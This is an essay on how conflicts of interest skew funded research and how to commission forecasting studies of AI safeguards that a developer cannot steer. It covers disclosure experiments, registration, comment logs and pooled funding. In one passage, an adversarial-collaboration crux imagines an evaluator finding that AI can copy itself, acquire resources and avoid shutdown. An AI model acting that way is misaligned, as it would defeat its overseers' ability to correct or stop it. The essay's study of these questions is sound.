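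With a warning, advisers exaggerated more than twice as much. Estimators moved further from the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their errors grew. Even so, their average guess was then almost exactly right, because everyone tended to underestimate the jars and the inflated advice pushed the average towards the truth. It also scattered the individual guesses more widely.

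That is a flaw in the experiment. The researchers tried to fix it in a study of 261 people that used real house prices and gave participants better information. The four houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average, compared with $236,000 from advisers with an undisclosed conflict of interest and $255,000 from those who had to disclose their conflict.

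The researchers proposed two explanations. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned people, or they may exaggerate to cancel out the distrust they expect. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes further tests of both. Participants judged misleading advice as less unethical when a disclosure came before it, which supports the first explanation. Evidence for the second was mixed. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group held back for fear of looking dishonest.

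The effect on advisers has been replicated. In its record for *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), FORRT lists one direct replication, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and counts it as successful. Sah again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict, but she found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice and thought the same was true of the original study. Loewenstein and colleagues had described the house-price results more strongly, writing that estimators earned less when advisers disclosed a conflict.

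Other experiments found that disclosure helps, for instance when people can punish bad advisers or when advisers have a reputation to protect. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) think those experiments made lying too easy to spot. The advisers often knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so any answer outside it was an obvious lie, and in one experiment the system punished such answers automatically. Cain co-wrote the original study and so has a stake in this argument, but the criticism fits forecasting well. Nobody can check a forecast about safeguards against a true value, so an institute that shades its conclusions will rarely get caught. Reputation doesn't always help either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy found that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse when advisers compete for clients.

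An institute that has named its funder might similarly feel that readers have been warned, and write a bolder summary than it otherwise would. This is only a possibility, since the students in the coin-jar study were in a very different position from researchers with careers to protect, but it is a good reason not to treat a funding statement as proof that the institute was careful.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a choice between two lotteries, one clearly better than the other. When advisers recommended the worse one for their own gain, 52% of people followed the advice. When advisers had to disclose their conflict of interest, 81% did. People trusted the advice less but felt awkward about seeming to accuse the adviser. The pressure weakened when they could decide in private or learned of the conflict from someone else. It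 therefore affects an official whom a developer's staff brief in person much more than someone who reads the study at home.

Knowing about a bias doesn't do much to remove it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The figures skewed the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. In another experiment by the same group, seeing unbiased advice at the same time did help, as long as people knew which adviser had the conflict of interest and the biased advice was clearly biased. This is another reason to read a funded study alongside one by people with other interests.

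### A checklist

The order matters, because a number is hard to ignore once you have seen it.

1. Before looking at the result, write down how much you think the safeguard helps and what finding would change your decision.
2. Write out the claim in full, with the harm, the period, the assumed condition, the comparator, every measure included and the group that answered. If you can't, stop here and ask the researchers for what is missing.
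3. Find out who paid, who advised and who supplied the models. Record "not stated" where the documents are silent, and don't fill the gap with a guess.
4. Work out which answer each of those people would have preferred. If the finding goes against a funder's interest, don't discount it for that funder.
5. Check the comparator, the panel and the briefing, and correct the estimate for any problem you can measure.
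6. Compare the summary with the full paper, and ask how many related studies the funder has kept private.
7. Look at the panel's record on questions with known answers, and put the study beside work by people with other interests.
8. Run the reversal test on the conclusion you intend to use.
9. Discount for the funder only to the extent that parts of the design are still hidden. You have already corrected for the faults you could see.

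Anyone who combines several studies should list the funder of each. This is an item on AMSTAR 2, a checklist for judging medical reviews, but *User experience of applying AMSTAR 2 to appraise systematic reviews* reports that the vast majority of reviews don't list these funders.

### Three invented studies

Developer X pays for a survey, and the institute running it publishes the contract, questionnaire, briefing and individual answers. The panel's median estimate is that stronger refusals remove 40% of the added risk, compared with the company's current refusals. The reader finds no serious fault and puts the chance that the study is biased at 5%. If the reader initially saw a 50% chance that the refusals work, the finding would raise it to 79%, compared with 80% for a study that is certainly independent. The reader should use the finding and name the funder when citing it.

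Developer Y also discloses its funding, but the institute publishes only a short summary, which states that "robust safeguards" cut the risk by 70%. The summary doesn't state what they were compared with, and Developer Y commented on drafts. At a 50% chance of tilt, even odds would rise to 68%, but this overstates what the reader has learned, because the summary doesn't make clear what the safeguards were or what the 70% refers to. The reader should not quote the 70% figure, and should ask for the questionnaire and leave the study out of any decision until it arrives.

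The last institute publishes its questionnaire, briefing and answers but no funding statement, and it hasn't replied to an email asking who paid. The reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer did, and a 30% chance of tilt if so, which makes 12% overall. The study would therefore raise even odds on the finding to 77%. That makes it more useful than Developer Y's study, even though Developer Y disclosed its funding. The reader can rely on it with some caution and should write "the authors do not state who funded this study". If it later turns out that a developer paid and the authors chose to hide it, the reader should put the chance of tilt much higher and recheck the design.

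## Commissioning a study that the funder cannot steer

A developer, institute or official who commissions a study can prevent many of the problems that readers would otherwise have to look for. This is best done before anyone has seen a forecast. A developer may well agree to let researchers publish the result when it can't predict what that will be, but it has much less reason to agree once it knows the result is bad.

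Researchers who trust themselves to resist a funder still need these protections. Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, argued at a workshop that people with a strong but shallow sense of professionalism may be more likely to accept such conflicts because they are confident they can control their effect (proceedings in National Academies, *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*, 2023).

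### The contract

The developer should pay fixed amounts at fixed stages, such as when the institute has collected the forecasts. These payments should be due whether or not the developer likes the report, so that it can't withhold money to get the conclusions changed. The developer may have to pay for a report it considers poor, but it can limit that risk by asking for a refund if the institute never delivers the data.

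An institute that receives a fixed payment may still hope for another contract from the developer. It could promise to take no other work from the developer for a year after publication, which would cost it income. Or the two could sign one contract for several studies, so that the developer has to pay for the later ones even if it dislikes the first.

The researchers also need the right to publish whatever they find. At the same workshop, the cardiologist Rita Redberg described a study at her university that found a generic thyroid drug equivalent to the branded drug Synthroid. A respected journal was about to publish the paper, but the contract gave the sponsor final approval, which delayed publication. The University of California now bans contracts that let a funder control publication. A forecasting institute could adopt the same rule for all its work so that its staff don't have to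 fight for the right to publish each study, though some developers would then go elsewhere.

A developer can still usefully check a draft for factual errors and details that would help an attacker. The contract could give it 30 days to point these out, after which the institute may publish without waiting for a reply. The contract needs to define security details narrowly, because a company could use the term to hide an embarrassing result. The definition should cover the wording of a prompt that defeats a filter, but normally not the share of attempted prompts that succeed. Both sides can choose an outside expert in advance to settle disputes for a modest fee.

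The contract should also let the institute name its funder from the first day, which Epoch AI's contract for FrontierMath didn't. With these terms in place, the institute could publish a role-of-funder statement like this model:

> Developer X paid the institute $300,000 in three fixed instalments, none of which depended on the results. It also gave the researchers free access to one unreleased model. Developer X proposed the topic and commented on two drafts of the questions, and we have published its comments with our replies. It did not choose the panel, write the briefing, see individual forecasts or take part in the analysis. It had 30 days to read the report and could ask us to correct factual errors or remove security details. It asked for five changes and we made three. We were free to publish any result. We have done two other forecasting studies for Developer X since January 2024,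 one of which remains private.

Real statements are shorter. HEI Energy, a research programme on oil and gas development whose funders include ExxonMobil and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), states on its *Sponsors* page that all its research is "selected, overseen, and reviewed independently" of those funders. This covers several of the most important decisions, but not the choice of topics or the right to delay publication.

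### Setting the questions

A developer that names only the general subject has almost no chance to steer the questions, but the researchers may ask about a safeguard that no company would use. A developer that helps write the questions can make them realistic, but it can also choose what the safeguard is compared with. For most studies, the best compromise is to let the developer comment in writing and to publish a log of every comment and how the institute responded. Here is an invented example of such a log for a survey about a jailbreak filter.

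| Developer's comment | Institute's response |
|---|---|
| Compare the filter with open release | Kept the company's current refusals as the main comparator and added open release as a second question |
| The definition of "jailbreak" leaves out attacks spread over several conversations | Accepted |
| Tell the panel that the filter blocked 99% of attempts in our tests | Accepted, with a list of the requests that got through and the result of an outside test |
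| Drop the question about stolen weights, which is outside the study's scope | Refused, because thieves could remove the filter |

Two of these suggestions would have made the developer look better by changing the comparison or narrowing the threat, and one improved the survey. A reader with the log can see this and recalculate the result if the institute accepted a suggestion it should have rejected. Keeping the log takes a few hours per draft. The log doesn't work if the real discussion happens by phone, so the institute should act only on written comments. Employees may also be less frank if they expect their remarks to be published, and publishing the comments under the company's name would help.

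Advisers with opposing interests can catch problems that the researchers miss. Someone from a publisher of open-weight models would object to a survey that compared a closed model only with open release. A security specialist who uses AI for defence would ask how refusals hinder defenders. Consulting several such advisers might add a month to the work. They may still share a bias, since rival developers could all prefer a result that makes voluntary safeguards look sufficient, so at least one adviser should come from outside the industry.

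### The panel and the briefing

The institute should write its selection rules before it collects any names, and keep the list from the developer until the forecasts are in. If it needs nominations, it can ask several parties for the same number of names and draw from them at random. Suppose the developer, a competitor, a university department and a government agency each nominate ten people, and the institute draws twelve. On average, three will be the developer's nominees, and the developer can't guarantee that any particular ally takes part. The draw may exclude the best-informed candidate, which is a real drawback in a field this small.

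Briefing papers can also come from opposing sides. The developer's safeguards team could write one, and people who defeat safeguards professionally could write another of the same length. Each panellist would read both, in random order. Writing the papers would take each side perhaps a week, and having both would make it much harder for one company to decide which evidence the panel sees.

An adversarial collaboration goes further by having people who disagree design and carry out the research together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May 2023. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to each other. They looked for "cruxes", the questions whose answers would most change their minds about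 whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of these questions would have answers by 2030.

The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median forecast of such a catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. For the median pair of forecasters, resolving one of the best cruxes would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between them. FRI's research director told Rodriguez and Harris in an interview that he saw no evidence that people would have agreed even after spending 1,000 hours on the project.

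In a commissioned study, preventing any one party from controlling the questions matters more than reaching agreement. The project also found a test that mattered to both groups: whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A safeguard study could likewise ask both groups in advance how their forecasts would change if skilled testers got past the filter within 40 hours.

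FRI's project also shows some things to avoid. Staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, referred some of the concerned experts. Rosenberg and colleagues disclose this, and it is sensible to ask people who know a camp well, but in a developer-funded study the referrals should come from someone outside the funder. Effort was also uneven, with the median sceptic working for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Rosenberg and colleagues report that both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, but a commenter on their post noted that the sceptics had left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Each camp could approve the other's summary of its arguments before the panel reads it.

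This method is expensive. If each participant had worked the median time for their group, the total would be about 1,220 hours. At an assumed $75 an hour, that would cost roughly $90,000, about six times the total pay for the first panel in the worm survey.

The researchers should also report the sceptics' and the concerned participants' answers separately. If every sceptic gives a lower answer than every concerned participant, the median of all 22 answers lies halfway between the sceptics' highest answer and the concerned participants' lowest, and may be a number that nobody on the panel believes.

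### Registering the analysis

Once the forecasts arrive, an analyst has a lot of freedom in choosing which result to report. A study might have two groups of forecasters, two scenarios of AI capability and two comparators. The analyst can use medians or means, and can report the fall in risk in percentage points, as a share of the total risk or as a share of the added risk. That makes 48 possible headline figures (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3), all of which could be calculated correctly.

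Registration removes most of this freedom. Before collecting any forecasts, the researchers deposit the final questions, the main measure and the rules for excluding answers in a public registry that dates the entry. This takes perhaps a day or two. They can still run other analyses if they label them as unplanned, as Hong and colleagues did in the Active Site trial.

The best-known evidence for registration comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

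| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |

If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. One clue to the cause is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they might have reported success in almost half the trials, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

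Kaplan and Irvin consider several rival explanations for the fall. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparators don't explain it. They think a lack of promising drugs is unlikely, because nearly all the treatments had done well in earlier research. They take two other possibilities more seriously. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything. The funding institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. They don't claim that registration caused the fall, and many other things may have changed around 2000.

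The dates in their tables are another reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so many of them probably registered after the work began. Registration could still have stopped those researchers from switching outcomes before publication, but it can't have shaped the original design. Null results are also common in very large trials generally. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 such trials found a significant benefit on the main outcome.

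The study provides little evidence about sponsors. Kaplan and Irvin found no link between industry support and positive results, but they had almost nothing to compare, because 23 of the 25 later trials had company money or donated drugs and the earlier papers often didn't mention such support.

Registration takes little enough effort that a commissioner can use it without settling the debate about how much it helps. It won't help if the developer has already persuaded the researchers to use a flattering comparator, because it locks that comparator in. It works best with a comment log, or with opponents who had to agree on the plan. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), researchers with different views about politics and stubbornness agreed on a plan to test three rival hypotheses. They registered both studies, which had 6,181 participants in total, in advance.

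If the developer has to take part in the analysis, an independent statistician can repeat the analysis. In 2005 the medical journal *JAMA* began to require this for papers whose sponsor had helped analyse the data. Redberg thought it was worth finding out whether the policy had worked.

### Publishing the forecasts

The institute should publish every registered result together with the individual forecasts. Anyone could then calculate the median of the individual reductions, exclude the developer's nominees, or use means instead of medians. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for its adversarial collaboration. Its *adversarial-collab* repository contains the participants' conditional forecasts, listed under aliases and labeled by camp, and the code behind the report's charts and tables.

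Releasing the data takes a few days' work and some care about privacy. On a panel of eight, colleagues may recognise a virologist with unusual views even under an alias. The institute can leave out job descriptions, or publish only each person's broad group. It should tell panellists what it will publish before they answer, since some officials will refuse to take part and others may give more guarded forecasts. According to Redberg, most data-sharing statements in company-funded medical papers are merely refusals to share the data.

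To guard against selective publication, the developer can also agree to a public list of all its studies with the institute, including the private ones.

### Pooled and matched money

An institute with one funder has to worry about losing it. When a developer and an organisation with different interests each pay half, the institute keeps half its budget if the developer withdraws. Finding the second funder can take months, and the two funders may want different studies.

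The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has worked like this since 1980. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) tells its history from its president's viewpoint. A 1977 law required vehicle companies to test the health effects of emissions, but the companies and EPA were on bad terms and produced what Greenbaum calls "dueling, defensive science". The institute's core money now comes from both. Its *HEI Sponsors* page describes the funding as typically balanced and lists 24 car, truck and engine companies.

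EPA and the companies agree on the members of the board. The board then appoints a research committee, which chooses the studies by competition, and a separate review committee, which comments on every result. The sponsors don't approve either committee. They can influence the five-year research plan, but not the selection, oversight or review of studies. The institute publishes negative as well as positive results. It takes no position on policy, because the board worries that people would read later findings as support for that position.

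The institute's reanalysis of two large American studies of air pollution and death rates, which EPA, the industry and Congress had all called for, is a good test of the arrangement. It largely confirmed the original findings, which was bad news for the companies that helped pay for it. Congress also had its own auditors at GAO examine the institute's structure and credibility after only six years, in *Air Quality Standards* (1986).

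But government money doesn't always offset industry influence. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) reports that the agency awarded the institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020. The award for 2025 to 2030 was only $15 million, and HigherGov, a website that tracks US government awards, lists protecting American car jobs among the agency's goals for that money. An agency with that goal may sometimes want the same answer as the car makers. Similarly, a government that wants its own AI industry to win could want the same answer as AI developers.

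The tobacco company Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017 with a pledge of about $80 million a year for twelve years, and was its only major source of money. The foundation described itself as independent and had rules to keep the company out of its decisions. But it also promoted research on cigarette alternatives, which Philip Morris was selling. The World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation and advised governments to do the same. Some of the research may have been good, but because the company gained so directly from one answer, written rules weren't enough to convince the people who most doubted the foundation's independence.

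The AI Safety Fund, which four developers and several philanthropies support, falls between the two. No single company can close it by leaving, but the philanthropies aren't much like a regulator, and some of them have financial ties to developers. When the fund made its first grants, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called the fund's manager, the Meridian Institute, an independent administrator. The Forum, which is the four developers' own industry body, now manages the money.

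The fund now separates its managers from its funders less than it used to, and less than the Health Effects Institute does. This doesn't show that any company has influenced a grant. A researcher who wants to use the fund for a forecasting study should ask whether member companies see the proposals, who chooses the reviewers and whether the grant guarantees the right to publish.

Pooling can also fail in practice. Sah described a hospital that set up a central fund for company money, then told doctors which companies had paid for their research and made them write thank-you notes. Lisa Bero worked at two institutions that tried pooling, and the companies withdrew, presumably because they would get neither recognition nor influence. Sah suggested that companies could publicise how much they give to independent research. That would give a developer some credit without telling it which study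 it had paid for.

### Rules for evaluators and auditors

Commissioners can't rely on any of the recent promises and laws on outside scrutiny of AI to keep a funder from steering a study. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. These evaluators could learn far more about a safeguard than a forecasting panel can. But the promises don't settle who chooses and pays the evaluators or whether the evaluators can publish a bad result. The promises also cover the testing of models, not surveys about them.

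California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, but it doesn't specify how independent those third parties must be. A developer could mention a forecasting study in that description, but the law sets no standard for the study.

The European Union's Digital Services Act is much more specific, although it applies to very large online platforms and search engines. They must pay for a yearly audit by an independent organisation. The auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result, audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or have sold it related services in the previous twelve months. A forecasting institute could write all of these limits into its contracts without waiting for a law that covers surveys.

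### What strict separation costs

Redberg wanted researchers to be independent of the sponsor in every part of the design, analysis and writing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply a similar principle to AI in their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They recommend that forecasting institutions "should be independent of the organizations whose futures they are predicting".

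One objection to keeping developers out of a study is that they have much of the knowledge a panel needs, and an independent panel that knows nothing about the safeguard may produce a useless estimate. Sarma and colleagues point out that the most informative data on how far AI is speeding up AI research belongs to the companies. (They also had three developers' models write most of their first draft, with people directing and checking the work.) Epoch AI prefers partners it can learn from, and credits its work with the electricity research organisation EPRI for more accurate estimates of AI's energy use.

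A developer can give the panel most of this knowledge without controlling the study. It can supply test results, answer written questions and explain why a scenario is unrealistic, as long as the researchers make the decisions and keep a log. Sarma and colleagues suggest sharing private data with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. A forecasting institute could get its facts the same way, which would also make it harder for one company to punish the institute by cutting off access.

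A developer may still refuse to show an unreleased model to researchers who are free to publish, and an institute that insists on its terms may get less information than one that doesn't. A better-informed private study could be the right choice for a decision inside the company, but the developer should buy it as private advice and not quote the result to a regulator as independent evidence.

A trustworthy study is possible on a small budget. Securing the right to publish, keeping a comment log, registering the study and anonymising the forecasts would together take perhaps two weeks of staff time. Opposing briefings would take a little more. A full adversarial collaboration or a matched fund makes sense mainly when a government or a whole industry intends to rely on the answer.
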